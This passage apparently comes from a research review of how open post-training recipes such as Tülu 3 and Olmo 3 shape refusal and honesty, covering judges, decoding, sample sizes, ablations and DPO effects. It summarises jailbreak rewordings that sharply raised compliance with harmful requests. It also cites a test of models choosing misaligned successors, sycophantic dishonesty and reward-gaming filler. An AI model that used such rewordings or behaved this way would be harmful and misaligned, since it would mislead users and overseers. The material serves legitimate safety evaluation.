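- They started SFT from the base model, whereas Ettinger and colleagues had started from the SFT version of Olmo 3 Think.
- They added multiple-choice questions to the SFT data so that the models would be used to the format of the tests.
- They cut the length limit for DPO examples from 8,192 tokens to 2,048. This kept 87 per cent of the responses complete and made training nine times faster.
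- They used different training software, with a setting that appears to give the model credit for predicting the user's requests as well as the answers.

Each change is reasonable for a group that had to spend most of its budget on pretraining. Refusals are short, so the lower length limit probably cut off few of them, but nobody has measured how the changes affected refusal, alone or together. Tice and colleagues also report inconsistent data counts. They mention 150,000 safety examples for SFT, but their counts for the three datasets add up to about 110,000. They give the number of preference pairs as 270,000, 259,922 and 150,000 in different places. Anyone trying to repeat their work would have to ask them which figures are right.

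The study's safety test measures which of two actions a model chooses in a described situation, rather than whether it refuses. For example, a model may have to choose between building a successor that shares the developers' goals and one that shares the model's own. The base model clearly mattered. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, one model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and another 9 per cent. Each model came from a single seed because pretraining more would have cost too much.

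The post-trained models were also much weaker than Olmo 3. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, the model with ordinary pretraining data scored 35 per cent, against 86 per cent for Olmo 3 7B. The weaker model's base had seen about a tenth as much text, and the missing stages of post-training probably widened the gap. Models trained on the same post-training data can differ this much in maths, so they may also differ in how well they learned to refuse.

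*Olmo Hybrid* is a cleaner comparison, because Ai2 used its own software and tried to change little besides the model's architecture. Three quarters of the layers keep a running summary of earlier text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Ai2 added some tool-use examples to the first SFT stage and kept the Instruct SFT and DPO data identical to Olmo 3's.

After Instruct SFT, the hybrid model and Olmo 3 7B both scored 6.7 per cent on the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard maths competition. After DPO on identical pairs, Olmo 3 scored 23.5 per cent and the hybrid 10.1 per cent. On AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares chat answers, the hybrid gained much more from the same pairs and finished 13 points ahead. At least for DPO, a dataset's effect therefore depends heavily on the model trained on it.

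Neither project reports a refusal rate, and neither do Banaei and colleagues or Barbero and colleagues. It is hard to find a full outside rerun of one of these recipes that reports how often the model gives harmful help. Evidence that open recipes are reproducible usually comes from benchmarks of knowledge, maths and instruction-following.

### Judging the answer or the reasoning

For a model that writes out its reasoning, the comparison between the rerun's unsafe rate and the original's depends on which part of the output the judge reads. A model might spend a page working out how to make a nerve agent and then answer, "I can't help with that." Companies that run closed models usually hide the reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of it.

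*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* therefore separates three measures. The written reasoning is called the trace.

- The answer unsafe rate is the share of final answers that the judge labels as harmful help.
- The trace-or-answer unsafe rate is the share of responses in which the judge labels the trace, the answer or both as harmful help, after reading them separately.
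- The full-output unsafe rate is the share of responses that the judge labels as harmful help when it reads the trace and the answer together.

In the nerve-agent example, the response as a whole is unsafe even though the answer is safe. A rerun could match the original's answer unsafe rate and still produce far more harmful reasoning. The study's rates for each Olmo 3 model cover only the answers, so they can't rule this out for the Think models.

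The full-output measure misses some responses that the answer measure flags as unsafe, even though the answer is part of the full output. The researchers collected 1,600 responses from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Weibo. In 41 of them, the judge labelled the answer unsafe when it read the answer alone and safe when it read the whole response. The judge can also miss harmful content because the software shortens long passages. If a passage has more than 6,000 characters, the judge gets only the first 4,000 and the last 2,000, so it would not see harmful instructions in the middle of a long trace.

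Reasoning models sometimes never reach an answer. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 765 of 1,200 harmful prompts, and the judge found 140 of those answers unsafe, which is 18.3 per cent of the answers or 11.7 per cent of the prompts. A model that reaches the length limit before answering has not refused, and it might comply if the limit were higher. Its unsafe rate therefore means little without the share of missing answers. All the Olmo 3 models in the study answered every prompt, so missing answers do not affect their rates.

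### Changing the judge

The study tested many models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. Two judge models then labelled the answers. The researchers instructed the first, Anthropic's general model Claude Haiku 4.5, to look for substantive harmful help. The second, a smaller model that comes with SORRY-Bench, decides whether an answer fulfils the request.

| Model | Unsafe according to Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fulfilled according to SORRY-Bench's judge |
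|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 5.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 12.3% | 28.2% |

The same Olmo model has an unsafe rate of 3.0 per cent under one judge and 14.2 per cent under the other. If two publications each reported one of these figures, it would be a mistake to conclude that a reproduction had failed. Neither figure can be treated as the true one, because the judges apply different rules and the researchers did not check the labels against human judgement.

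Using the same judge for the original and the rerun removes most of this problem. But Claude Haiku 4.5 rates GPT-5.5 as safer than the small Qwen2.5-1.5B model, while SORRY-Bench's judge rates it as less safe. Judges can also differ on whether a rerun is as safe as the original, so it is worth using at least two. One of them should have open weights, as SORRY-Bench's judge does, because a company can withdraw a closed judge just as it can withdraw a closed teacher model.

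### Changing the prompts

A model can also do well on one set of requests and badly on another, or even on the same requests in different words. The study tested a range of models on SORRY-Bench requests rewritten in 20 styles, such as slang, appeals to authority, ciphers and translations. Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1 per cent of the requests in their original wording and 91.5 per cent with the most effective rewording, which misrepresents the purpose of the request. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 23.2 to 58.5 per cent when the rewording used an appeal to logic to argue for the request.

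The researchers did not include the Olmo 3 models in this part, so it is unclear how much their refusals depend on wording. WildJailbreak is meant to teach models to resist tricks of wording, but a rerun that had lost this resistance might still match the original on plainly worded requests.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. Most models fulfilled very few requests written in cipher, perhaps because they could not read them. Failing to understand a request is not a safety behaviour, and a more capable base model trained with the same recipe may not have this problem.

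Two models can behave differently even if they have the same unsafe rate on the same prompts. For example, each might give harmful help on 18 of 450 requests, with only three of those requests in common. One might fail mostly on fraud and the other on weapons.

### Settings and hardware

The software that runs a language model chooses each next token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Otherwise the software samples a token, and a higher temperature setting gives unlikely tokens a better chance. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested several temperatures on Olmo 3 7B Instruct after SFT. Up to a temperature of 1.0, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0 and 4.1 per cent. At 1.3 it rose to 8.3 per cent, and the rate on AILuminate, a set of 1,200 harmful prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons,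 rose from about 6 to 14.1 per cent. At 1.6 the text was becoming incoherent, and SORRY-Bench's judge found no fulfilled requests. A developer who tests at a temperature of 0.7 and an outsider who tests at 1.0 should therefore get similar results for this model, but it would be wise not to go higher.

Greedy decoding doesn't sample at random, so the same model should always give the same answers. The researchers happened to run this Olmo model twice with the same greedy settings, and only 63 per cent of the SORRY-Bench responses and 55 per cent of the AILuminate responses were identical. The unsafe rates in the two runs were 3.0 and 3.9 per cent on SORRY-Bench, and 4.8 and 5.4 per cent on AILuminate. The likely cause is again rounding, since a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and everything after that token may then differ.

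A difference of about one percentage point can thus appear without any new training. The problem was worse in another part of the study, where the researchers trained a version of VibeThinker-3B to be safer and compared it with the original twice, using the same recorded settings. Its unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the original's in one comparison and 5.5 points lower in the other. After that, they generated eight answers per prompt and averaged the labels.

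The hardware and software used for testing also affect the results. Chen and colleagues found that measuring the same model on a different type of GPU changed their internal comparison about as much as a new training seed did, so they withdrew one of their earlier conclusions. *Olmo Hybrid* reports that its post-trained model's scores dropped sharply unless two features that speed up the software running it were turned off. Someone who ran the downloaded model with the usual settings might blame the recipe for low scores caused by the test setup.

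### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the original model gives harmful help on 18 of 450 prompts and the rerun on 27 of 450. The unsafe rates are 4 and 6 per cent. To see whether chance could explain the gap, one divides it by its standard error, which is roughly how much such a gap varies when one draws new prompts:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.06 \times 0.94}{450}} \approx 0.0145$$

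The gap of 0.02 is about 1.4 standard errors. If the models were equally safe, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in six, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference.

It is also weak evidence that the two models are the same. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.8 to +4.8 points, so the rerun might be slightly safer than the original or more than twice as unsafe. With 450 prompts per model, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect a true difference between 4 and 6 per cent only about 28 per cent of the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, one needs

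$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.06 \times 0.94)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}860$$

prompts per model. The number 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The 321 HarmBench requests in the Tülu 3 evaluation fall far short of this, while AILuminate and SORRY-Bench together come close with 1,640.

Anyone claiming a successful reproduction has to show that the gap between the two models is small, and failing to find a gap does not show this. They should decide in advance how large a gap they would accept. If both models have a true unsafe rate of 5 per cent, a test needs about 2,030 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rates differ by less than two percentage points.

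These figures assume that each model gets its own prompts. If both models answer the same prompts, one can often learn more from fewer. Suppose that, out of 450 prompts, the original answers 18 unsafely (4 per cent) and the rerun answers 27 unsafely (6 per cent). If both models fail on 15 of the same prompts, the original fails alone on 3 and the rerun fails alone on 12. If the models were equally safe, each of those 15 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.5 per cent of the time. But if both models fail on just 6 of the same prompts, the disagreements split 12 to 21, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 16 per cent of the time. To tell these cases apart, one needs both models' labels for every prompt, which developers seldom publish with their safety scores.

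Generating several answers to each prompt helps in some situations and is useless in others. If every prompt has a 5 per cent chance of drawing out harmful help, eight answers per prompt are as good as eight times as many prompts. If 5 per cent of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the extra answers add no information, and only more prompts will help. Real models lie somewhere in between. In symbols, if $p_i$ is the chance that prompt $i$ gets harmful help and $K$ is the number of answers to each prompt, the variance of a prompt's average label is

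$$\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]$$

and a larger $K$ shrinks only the second term.

Testing on more prompts does not remove the noise from training. A test on 100,000 prompts would measure two models' unsafe rates almost exactly, but each model is only one of many its recipe could produce. If new seeds typically shift the unsafe rate by one percentage point either way, two runs of the same recipe will typically differ by about 1.4 points, and a two-point gap between an original and a rerun would not be unusual. Judging whether a gap is larger than training noise would produce requires training several models with the same recipe and testing each for refusal. For Tülu 3 8B, five complete reruns would cost roughly $8,500 in computing time.

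## Which parts of a recipe produce refusal

To test whether part of a recipe teaches a model to refuse, researchers can leave that part out, repeat the training and compare the two models. This is called an ablation. Ai2 ran several ablations while developing its recipes and published safety scores for each training stage, which show where refusal becomes stronger or weaker.

### Removing the safety data

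Lambert and colleagues removed the safety datasets from the Tülu 3 SFT data and trained the 8B model on the rest. The Ai2 safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. They also removed other ingredients, one at a time. "Persona data" in the table below means maths, coding and instruction-following problems that a language model wrote from the viewpoint of invented characters.

| Data removed | Share of SFT examples | Ai2 safety score | Average of the eleven other tests |
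|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 93.1 | 57.1 |
| Safety datasets | 12% | 74.7 | 56.5 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 11% | 95.2 | 55.6 |
| Persona data | 30% | 93.9 | 55.3 |
| Maths data | 36% | 93.5 | 55.0 |

The shares follow from the published counts, and the persona and maths data overlap.

Only removing the safety data lowered the safety score, and it had the smallest effect on everything else. Scores for coding, reading comprehension and instruction-following fell by just under two points each, while those for maths rose by about one. Lambert and colleagues call the safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that the data affect the model's safety and little else. The small losses on other tests may come from training on fewer examples, because the models also got worse on average when the developers used smaller samples of the whole mix.

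The drop in safety is too large to be seed noise, because it lowers the average of the twelve tests by 1.5 points, five times the range across 8B runs with different seeds. The ablation is weaker evidence about requests that differ from the training data, because two of the six safety tests come from the same datasets as the safety examples, and safety is the only skill for which Lambert and colleagues held out no test during development.

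Removing WildChat raised the safety score by two points. Something in its conversations may weaken refusal a little, perhaps GPT-4's answers to dubious requests, although a two-point difference between single runs could also be chance. The larger share of safety examples in the remaining data seems unlikely to explain the rise. Removing WildChat increased that share only from 12 to 13 per cent, while removing the maths data increased it to 18 per cent and raised the score by only 0.4 points.

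### What the safety score rewards

A score of 74.7 is easier to interpret when compared with the scores two useless models would get. The Ai2 safety score gives equal weight to six tests. On four of them, only refusals count as correct. The other two, XSTest and WildJailbreak, also contain harmless prompts that the model should answer.

A model that never refused would score 0 on each of the four tests, 56 on XSTest and 50 on WildJailbreak, for an average of about 18. A model that refused everything would score 100 on each of the four tests, 44 on XSTest and 50 on WildJailbreak, for an average of about 82. These figures assume that the harmful and harmless parts of WildJailbreak have equal weight, an inference from the results of weak models. For example, Ministral 8B refused only 16 per cent of the prompts in one jailbreak test but still scored 50.7 on WildJailbreak. If each WildJailbreak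 prompt had equal weight instead, the averages would be about 11 and 89.

The Tülu 3 model without safety data scores far above the lower figure, so it must still refuse many harmful requests. The upper figure shows that the average can reward over-refusal, since a model that refused every request would get a higher safety score than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 75.2. The average therefore needs to be read alongside the XSTest result.

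Tülu 3 8B scored 90.4 on XSTest after SFT, so it did not reach 93.1 by refusing indiscriminately. Lambert and colleagues found that prompts such as those in CoCoNot helped prevent over-refusal. A model trained on only the refusals from the safety datasets, without the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, would probably refuse too much.

### Where the other refusals come from

The Tülu 3 recipe without any dedicated safety data produced a model about as safe, by this score, as Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model. That model's refusals must come from either the base model or the ordinary SFT data.

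The base model can explain only part of the 74.7 score. Lambert and colleagues also tested Llama 3.0 and 3.1 models of the same size trained on other SFT datasets. The models trained on RLHFlow SFT V2 and MAmmoTH2 scored 43.5 and 47.8, while the one trained on the older Tülu 2 data scored 70.7. Because the base models are so similar, the gap of up to 31 points has to come largely from the data.

WildChat is a plausible source of refusals. Some of its conversations overlapped with Ai2's safety tests, so people evidently sent GPT-4 harmful requests, and GPT-4 presumably declined many of those that stayed in the data. A model trained to imitate GPT-4's answers would learn to refuse even if no example were labelled as safety data.

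Removing the WildChat conversations raised the safety score, which seems to contradict this, but the safety datasets were still in the mix and could produce refusal on their own. If both sources produce refusal, removing either one may change little, and only removing both would show what they contribute. Lambert and colleagues' table includes no model with both removed. An outside group could train one from the published files, or delete every answer in the data that opens with a refusal and train on the rest.

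People who borrow only the ordinary part of an open recipe may still get a fairly safe model, because it learns the teachers' habits from their answers. If they then have a more compliant teacher rewrite those answers, they could lose much of that safety without changing anything labelled as safety data.

### Effects on other skills

While preparing Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues tested how safety data affects other skills. They combined 100,000 reasoning examples from an extended version of OpenThoughts3 with up to 100,000 examples of one other kind, and trained an internal OLMo 2 model on each mixture.

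| Test | Reasoning data only | With safety data | With real conversations | With persona instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval) | 19.0 | 33.0 | 38.5 | 34.2 |
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 35.7 | 40.9 | 48.8 | 70.4 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 52.4 | 53.8 | 58.3 | 64.1 |
| Maths (MATH) | 74.6 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 35.4 | 31.7 | 28.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of nine tests | 39.2 | 40.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 |

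Here the safety data also raised the chat score by 14 points, probably because the reasoning data contain little ordinary conversation. The safety datasets are full of everyday language, and many of their prompts are harmless and get a helpful answer. In the Tülu 3 mix, other datasets already taught the model to chat, so removing the safety data left the chat score unchanged at 12.4. Whether safety data affect other skills therefore depends on the rest of the mix.

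The HumanEval coding score was 3.7 points lower with the safety data than without it, a difference of six problems out of 164. A difference of that size could be chance. It also has no obvious connection with refusal, since real conversations and persona instructions lowered the score by more. A model that sees more text of other kinds may be worse at keeping to the format of a coding test.

None of the nine tests in this comparison measures safety, so the results show how the safety data affected other skills but not how much refusal it produced. A developer who chose a mix by the average score alone would have no reason to prefer safety data to more conversations.

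### Preference training and disguised requests

After SFT, the Tülu 3 models became less safe by Ai2's own score. The breakdown for the 8B model shows which refusals it lost.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| WildGuardMix test set | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
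| WildJailbreak | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Do-Anything-Now has 300 prompts, which wrap harmful requests from HarmBench in jailbreak templates. The model refused about 265 of them after SFT and 186 at the end of training. The finished model still refused about 95 per cent of HarmBench requests without the templates. Post-training after SFT therefore made the model much easier to trick, but it still refused most plain requests. The 70B model shows the same pattern, with its Do-Anything-Now score falling from 93.7 to 67.7 and its HarmBench score only from 98.8 to 97.8.

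Meanwhile, the XSTest score rose by three points at 8B. About 13 more of its 450 prompts got the right kind of response, probably because the model had stopped refusing some of the harmless ones. DPO seems to have made the model more willing to comply in general, which helps with harmless requests but also makes it more likely to comply with disguised requests for malware.

How Lambert and colleagues built the preference pairs may explain this. GPT-4o rated the answers on four criteria, none of which is about harm, and a refusal can easily score low on helpfulness. A different judge using the same criteria might not have changed much. When the developers had five different models rate answers to the same 10,000 general prompts, the safety scores after DPO ranged only from 61.6 to 62.8. However, few of those prompts were probably harmful, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the judges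 would rate answers to borderline requests.

The developers also chose the preference data for the best average over all their tests. DPO raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5, while its safety score fell by 5.9 points. In an average that weights the two equally, the gain outweighs the loss. A developer who cared more about jailbreaks could have picked a different mix from the same pool of data.

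### Conflicting results for Olmo 3

Two sets of measurements conflict on whether DPO makes Olmo 3 safer. Ettinger and colleagues report slightly higher safety scores after DPO for both 7B models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports higher unsafe rates after DPO for the same released models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

| Olmo 3 7B model | Ai2 safety score (higher is safer) | Unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe rate on AILuminate |
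|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, after SFT | 89.5 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 89.9 | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after RLVR | 87.6 | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 65.8 | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 67.7 | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after RLVR | 70.7 | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The rise in the unsafe rates is probably real. On AILuminate's 1,200 prompts, the Instruct model's increase is about four standard errors and the Think model's about three. Both models also fulfilled more harmful requests after DPO when scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, with Instruct rising from 14.2 to 24.9 per cent and Think from 34.9 to 46.3 per cent.

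Both sets of results can be right, because the unsafe rate covers only harmful requests, while the Ai2 score also covers harmless ones. Suppose that before DPO a model refuses 190 of XSTest's 200 unsafe requests and answers 215 of its 250 harmless ones, for a score of 405 out of 450, or 90.0 per cent. If DPO makes the model slightly more compliant, it might refuse 184 of the unsafe requests and answer 225 of the harmless ones, for a score of 409, or 90.9 per cent. The score rises even though the model now complies with 8 per cent of the unsafe requests instead of 5 per cent.

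Something like this happened to Tülu 3, whose XSTest score rose while its HarmBench score fell. For Olmo 3 it remains a hypothesis. The choice of prompts could also matter, because most of Ai2's tests contain jailbreaks, while the SORRY-Bench requests in this comparison use their original, plain wording. DPO could have made Olmo 3 more resistant to one kind of request and less resistant to another. The Instruct model's gain of 0.4 points on the Ai2 score is small enough to treat as no change.

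Training on the preference data could reduce safety somewhat, because many of the preferred answers come from Qwen 3 32B, which often complies with disguised harmful requests. At 32B, Ai2's own safety score for Instruct fell from 92.1 to 88.9 after DPO, while the score for Think rose by half a point.

The low unsafe rate of Instruct after SFT also needs a check for over-refusal. This model gave harmful help least often of the twelve Olmo 3 models tested, but the study acknowledges that a test with harmless prompts is still needed. Without one, the figures cannot show whether DPO reduced appropriate refusals or partly corrected excessive ones.

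### Reinforcement learning without safety examples

Refusal also changed during reinforcement learning, though only slightly for Tülu 3. The safety score fell by 1.7 points at 8B and 0.7 at 70B, and rose by 1.2 at 405B. Lambert and colleagues chose the final 8B model for its results in maths and instruction-following, so a small loss of safety would not have affected the choice. The 70B model stayed close to its DPO version during this stage, which helps explain why its refusals hardly changed.

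Reinforcement learning made Olmo 3 Think 7B safer, as measured by both the Ai2 score and the unsafe rates. For Instruct, the Ai2 score fell by 2.3 points, and the unsafe rate fell on one set of prompts and rose on the other.

A set of experimental models called RL-Zero shows how much refusal depends on what the training rewards. Ettinger and colleagues made them by applying reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo 3 7B base model, with no SFT or DPO, so the models never saw post-training examples of refusals to imitate. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench, again with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, were as follows.

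| Model | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% |
| Trained on general chat | 55.7% |
| Trained on maths | 35.1% |
| Trained on code | 25.7% |
| Trained on a mix | 20.2% |
| Trained on instruction-following | 10.3% |

General chat training produced the most help with harmful requests. The model that scores chat answers may well give thorough answers to such requests a high score. The low unsafe rate after instruction-following training is harder to explain. The reward there depends only on meeting formal constraints, so the trained model can get full reward for text that contains nothing useful. It may have learned to write harmless filler rather than to refuse, and either would lower the unsafe rate. The comparison with the base model is also rough, because the base model received the requests as plain text and the others received them in a chat format.

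The largest change in safety after SFT came from continuing the reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues first released Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 training steps, with a safety score of 68.8. They then continued the run to 2,300 steps, with more passes over the same data, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which scored 83.6.

Several explanations are possible:

- The extra steps greatly improved instruction-following. The score on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Among the RL-Zero models, training on instruction-following also went along with the lowest unsafe rate, so the two may share a cause.
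- Any leftover safety prompts whose reference answer is a refusal would have rewarded refusing again with each further pass over the data.
- The judge of the chat answers may favour refusals even without a reference answer. It is Qwen 3 32B with its reasoning switched off, and in that mode the model itself has a safety score of 81.6.
- The model may have begun to refuse more of everything. Since a model that refuses every request would score about 82, an average of 83.6 does not rule this out.

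The harmless prompts in XSTest and WildJailbreak can be used to check for the last of these. One could test the leftover prompts by deleting them and repeating the run, preferably at 7B. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the 7B model's reinforcement learning in six days with their faster software and got similar performance, so a well-equipped university group could run the experiment. Until someone does, people following the recipe can't be sure which part of the data to keep to get the gain in safety. They should at least copy the number of steps, because stopping at 750 gives a much less safe model.

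### Reasoning models and their teachers

OpenThinker3 7B and OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B have safety scores of 31.6 and 30.3, not far above the roughly 18 that a model would get for never refusing. Since OpenThinker3 had only SFT, the fairest comparison is with Olmo 3 Think 7B after SFT, which scored 65.8.

OpenThinker3 and Olmo 3 Think both learned from OpenThoughts3 prompts, but Ai2 added about 90,000 safety examples for Olmo. These examples probably account for much of the 34-point gap, but not all of it, because Ai2 also added conversations and instruction-following data and started from a different base model. OpenThinker3 is also worse at following instructions, scoring 51.7 on IFEval against 77.9 for Olmo 3 Think after SFT. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the developers of OpenReasoning Nemotron used any safety data.

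Olmo 3 Think is much less safe than Olmo 3 Instruct, although both learned from nearly the same safety prompts. The difference is largest after SFT, at 24 points for the 7B models and 27 points for the 32B models. This difference must come from how the models answer those prompts, or from how they answer in general.

One possible cause is the teacher, the model that wrote the safety answers in the training data. For Think, this was DeepSeek R1. Ettinger and colleagues built the Instruct data on the OLMo 2 mix, whose safety answers come largely from GPT-4o. If they kept those answers, Instruct had a more cautious teacher. The scores of related models fit this explanation. OLMo 2 7B Instruct scores 91.1, close to Olmo 3 Instruct. DeepSeek's 32B model, which was trained on R1's answers, scores 63.6, close to the 64.8 of Olmo 3 Think 32B after SFT.

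Reasoning itself is another candidate. Users can switch the reasoning of Qwen 3 models on and off without changing the weights, which removes differences in training from the comparison. In Ai2's tests, Qwen 3 32B scores 81.6 with reasoning off and 69.0 with it on. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* did the same with four smaller Qwen 3 models and found that reasoning raised the unsafe rate of the final answers every time:

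| Qwen 3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase for the 8B model could be chance. If reasoning lowers Olmo 3's score as much as it lowers Qwen 3 32B's, it would explain about half of the gap between the 32B Think and Instruct models after SFT.

Reasoning does not have to make a model less safe, though. Qwen 3 VL, a later series that also handles images, has separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions, and at 8B the reasoning version has the higher safety score, 82.9 against 77.7. After the longer reinforcement learning, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B came within six points of its Instruct counterpart.

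Olmo 3 Instruct shows that SFT can repair a reasoning model's weak refusals. Ai2 trained it from the SFT version of Olmo 3 Think, which scored 65.8 on safety at 7B. After another round of SFT, with about 5 per cent of the examples from the safety datasets, the score rose to 89.5. But this round changed the safety answers and also taught the model to answer without reasoning, so the result doesn't show which change raised the score.

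An outside group could separate the effect of the teacher model from that of reasoning by replacing only the safety answers in the Think data. A more cautious reasoning model would write new answers to the same 90,000 prompts. The group would then repeat the SFT stage at 7B and test the resulting model on harmful and harmless requests. If the score rose to about 90 without more over-refusal, the teacher would be the main cause. If it stayed near 66, reasoning would be the more likely cause.

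## Honesty in open recipes

A judge can usually tell from an answer whether a model has refused. Honesty is harder to test because it also depends on what the model represents as true, which the answer alone does not show.

Suppose a model has learned from its training text that a treaty dates from 1847, when the correct date is 1848. If it answers 1847, it is honest but wrong. If a user insists on 1848 and the model agrees while still representing the date as 1847, its answer is accurate but dishonest. Agreeing would be honest if the user's remark had changed what the model represents. A test that checks only whether answers are true would fail the model for honestly answering 1847 and pass it for dishonestly agreeing to 1848.

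### Five kinds of honesty

Researchers use the word "honesty" for at least five behaviours. The last column of the table shows what the Tülu 3 recipe contains for each.

| Behaviour | Typical failure | Training in Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Repeating a common misconception | Factual examples; GPT-4o's truthfulness ratings |
| Calibrated confidence | Being 95 per cent sure but right only 70 per cent of the time | No dataset of its own |
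| Admitting ignorance | Inventing a missing fact | CoCoNot |
| Not flattering the user | Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | No dataset of its own |
| True statements about itself | Claiming to be ChatGPT, or to have had breakfast | Hand-written answers; CoCoNot |

True answers and calibrated confidence depend largely on how much the model knows, while the other three depend more on whether its answers match what it represents internally.

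### What the recipes train

CoCoNot is best known as a safety dataset, but four of its five categories concern honesty more than harm. Lambert and colleagues call them incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate and humanizing requests:

- An incomplete request lacks something that the answer depends on, or assumes something false. An example is "Which of the two is cheaper?" with no mention of which two.
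- An unsupported request asks for something the model cannot do, such as listening to a recording.
- An indeterminate request has no settled answer, like the question about Shakespeare's breakfast.
- A humanizing request treats the model as a person, for example by asking about its childhood.

When a question has a problem, the right response is usually to point it out. CoCoNot, including its unsafe requests, makes up only 1.2 per cent of the Tülu 3 SFT examples, so the model is trained on far more questions that it should simply answer.

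The preference data address honesty more directly, because honesty and truthfulness are two of the four qualities that GPT-4o rated. But the recipe averages those ratings with the ones for helpfulness and instruction-following. Suppose one answer contains a convincing but invented reference and gets 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following, 3 for honesty and 3 for truthfulness. Another answer, which says that the model knows of no such reference, gets 2, 3, 5 and 5. The averages are 4.0 and 3.75, so DPO would train the model to prefer the invented reference. GPT-4o is also given only the text of an answer. It can notice claims that are false or sound too confident, but it cannot check whether a claim matches what the model that wrote the answer represents.

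Olmo 3 relies on these ratings less. In all the pairs for Think and about half of those for Instruct, the larger Qwen model's answer is marked as preferred whether or not that answer is honest.

Lambert and colleagues wrote answers by hand to 24 prompts about the model itself and repeated each ten times in the SFT data. They also deleted answers from other sources that contained information about models or their developers. Without this filter, a model that imitates GPT-4o's answers might introduce itself as an OpenAI product. This training teaches the model a few correct facts about itself, but not to describe accurately how it arrived at an answer.

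### Why TruthfulQA is a weak measure

The Tülu 3 evaluation includes one test with an obvious connection to honesty, TruthfulQA. It consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a misconception, such as whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis. Lambert and colleagues list it as a test of knowledge, which is fair.

They found that the score fell as they trained on larger samples of the SFT mix, although the average over all tests rose. The 8B model trained on the full mix scored 46.8, below the 49.4 of a similar model trained on the older Tülu 2 data. Removing the persona data raised the score to 48.9, while removing the safety datasets lowered it to 45.5. These differences are small and come from single runs. DPO then raised the score to 56.1 at 8B and from 55.7 to 67.9 at 70B. RLVR changed it by about a point or less.

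It would be a mistake to conclude that SFT made the model less honest and DPO made it more so. Lambert and colleagues use a multiple-choice version, known as MC2, in which the model does not write an answer. The score is the share of probability that it gives to the true options:

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{\text{true}} p}{\sum_{\text{true}} p + \sum_{\text{false}} p}$$

If a model assigns 55 per cent of its probability to the true options and 45 per cent to the false ones, it scores 55. If further training raises the share on the true options to 80 per cent, the score rises to 80, even though the model favours the same options as before. A later experiment on the same models shows that DPO does make Tülu 3 more confident in its answers, so this may account for part of the gain.

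The test also gives a low score to a model that honestly repeats a misconception. A test of honesty in the strict sense has to establish what the model represents as true before checking what it tells a user. MASK, a 2025 benchmark, does this by asking a question neutrally and then asking it again in a situation that pressures the model to lie.

Olmo 3's main test suite appears to include no honesty test, not even TruthfulQA. Ai2 could therefore have made the model much less honest without its headline scores showing it.

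### Admitting ignorance

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise questions that they should not answer outright. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. A model abstains if it asks for the weight, explains what is missing or says that it does not know. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time.

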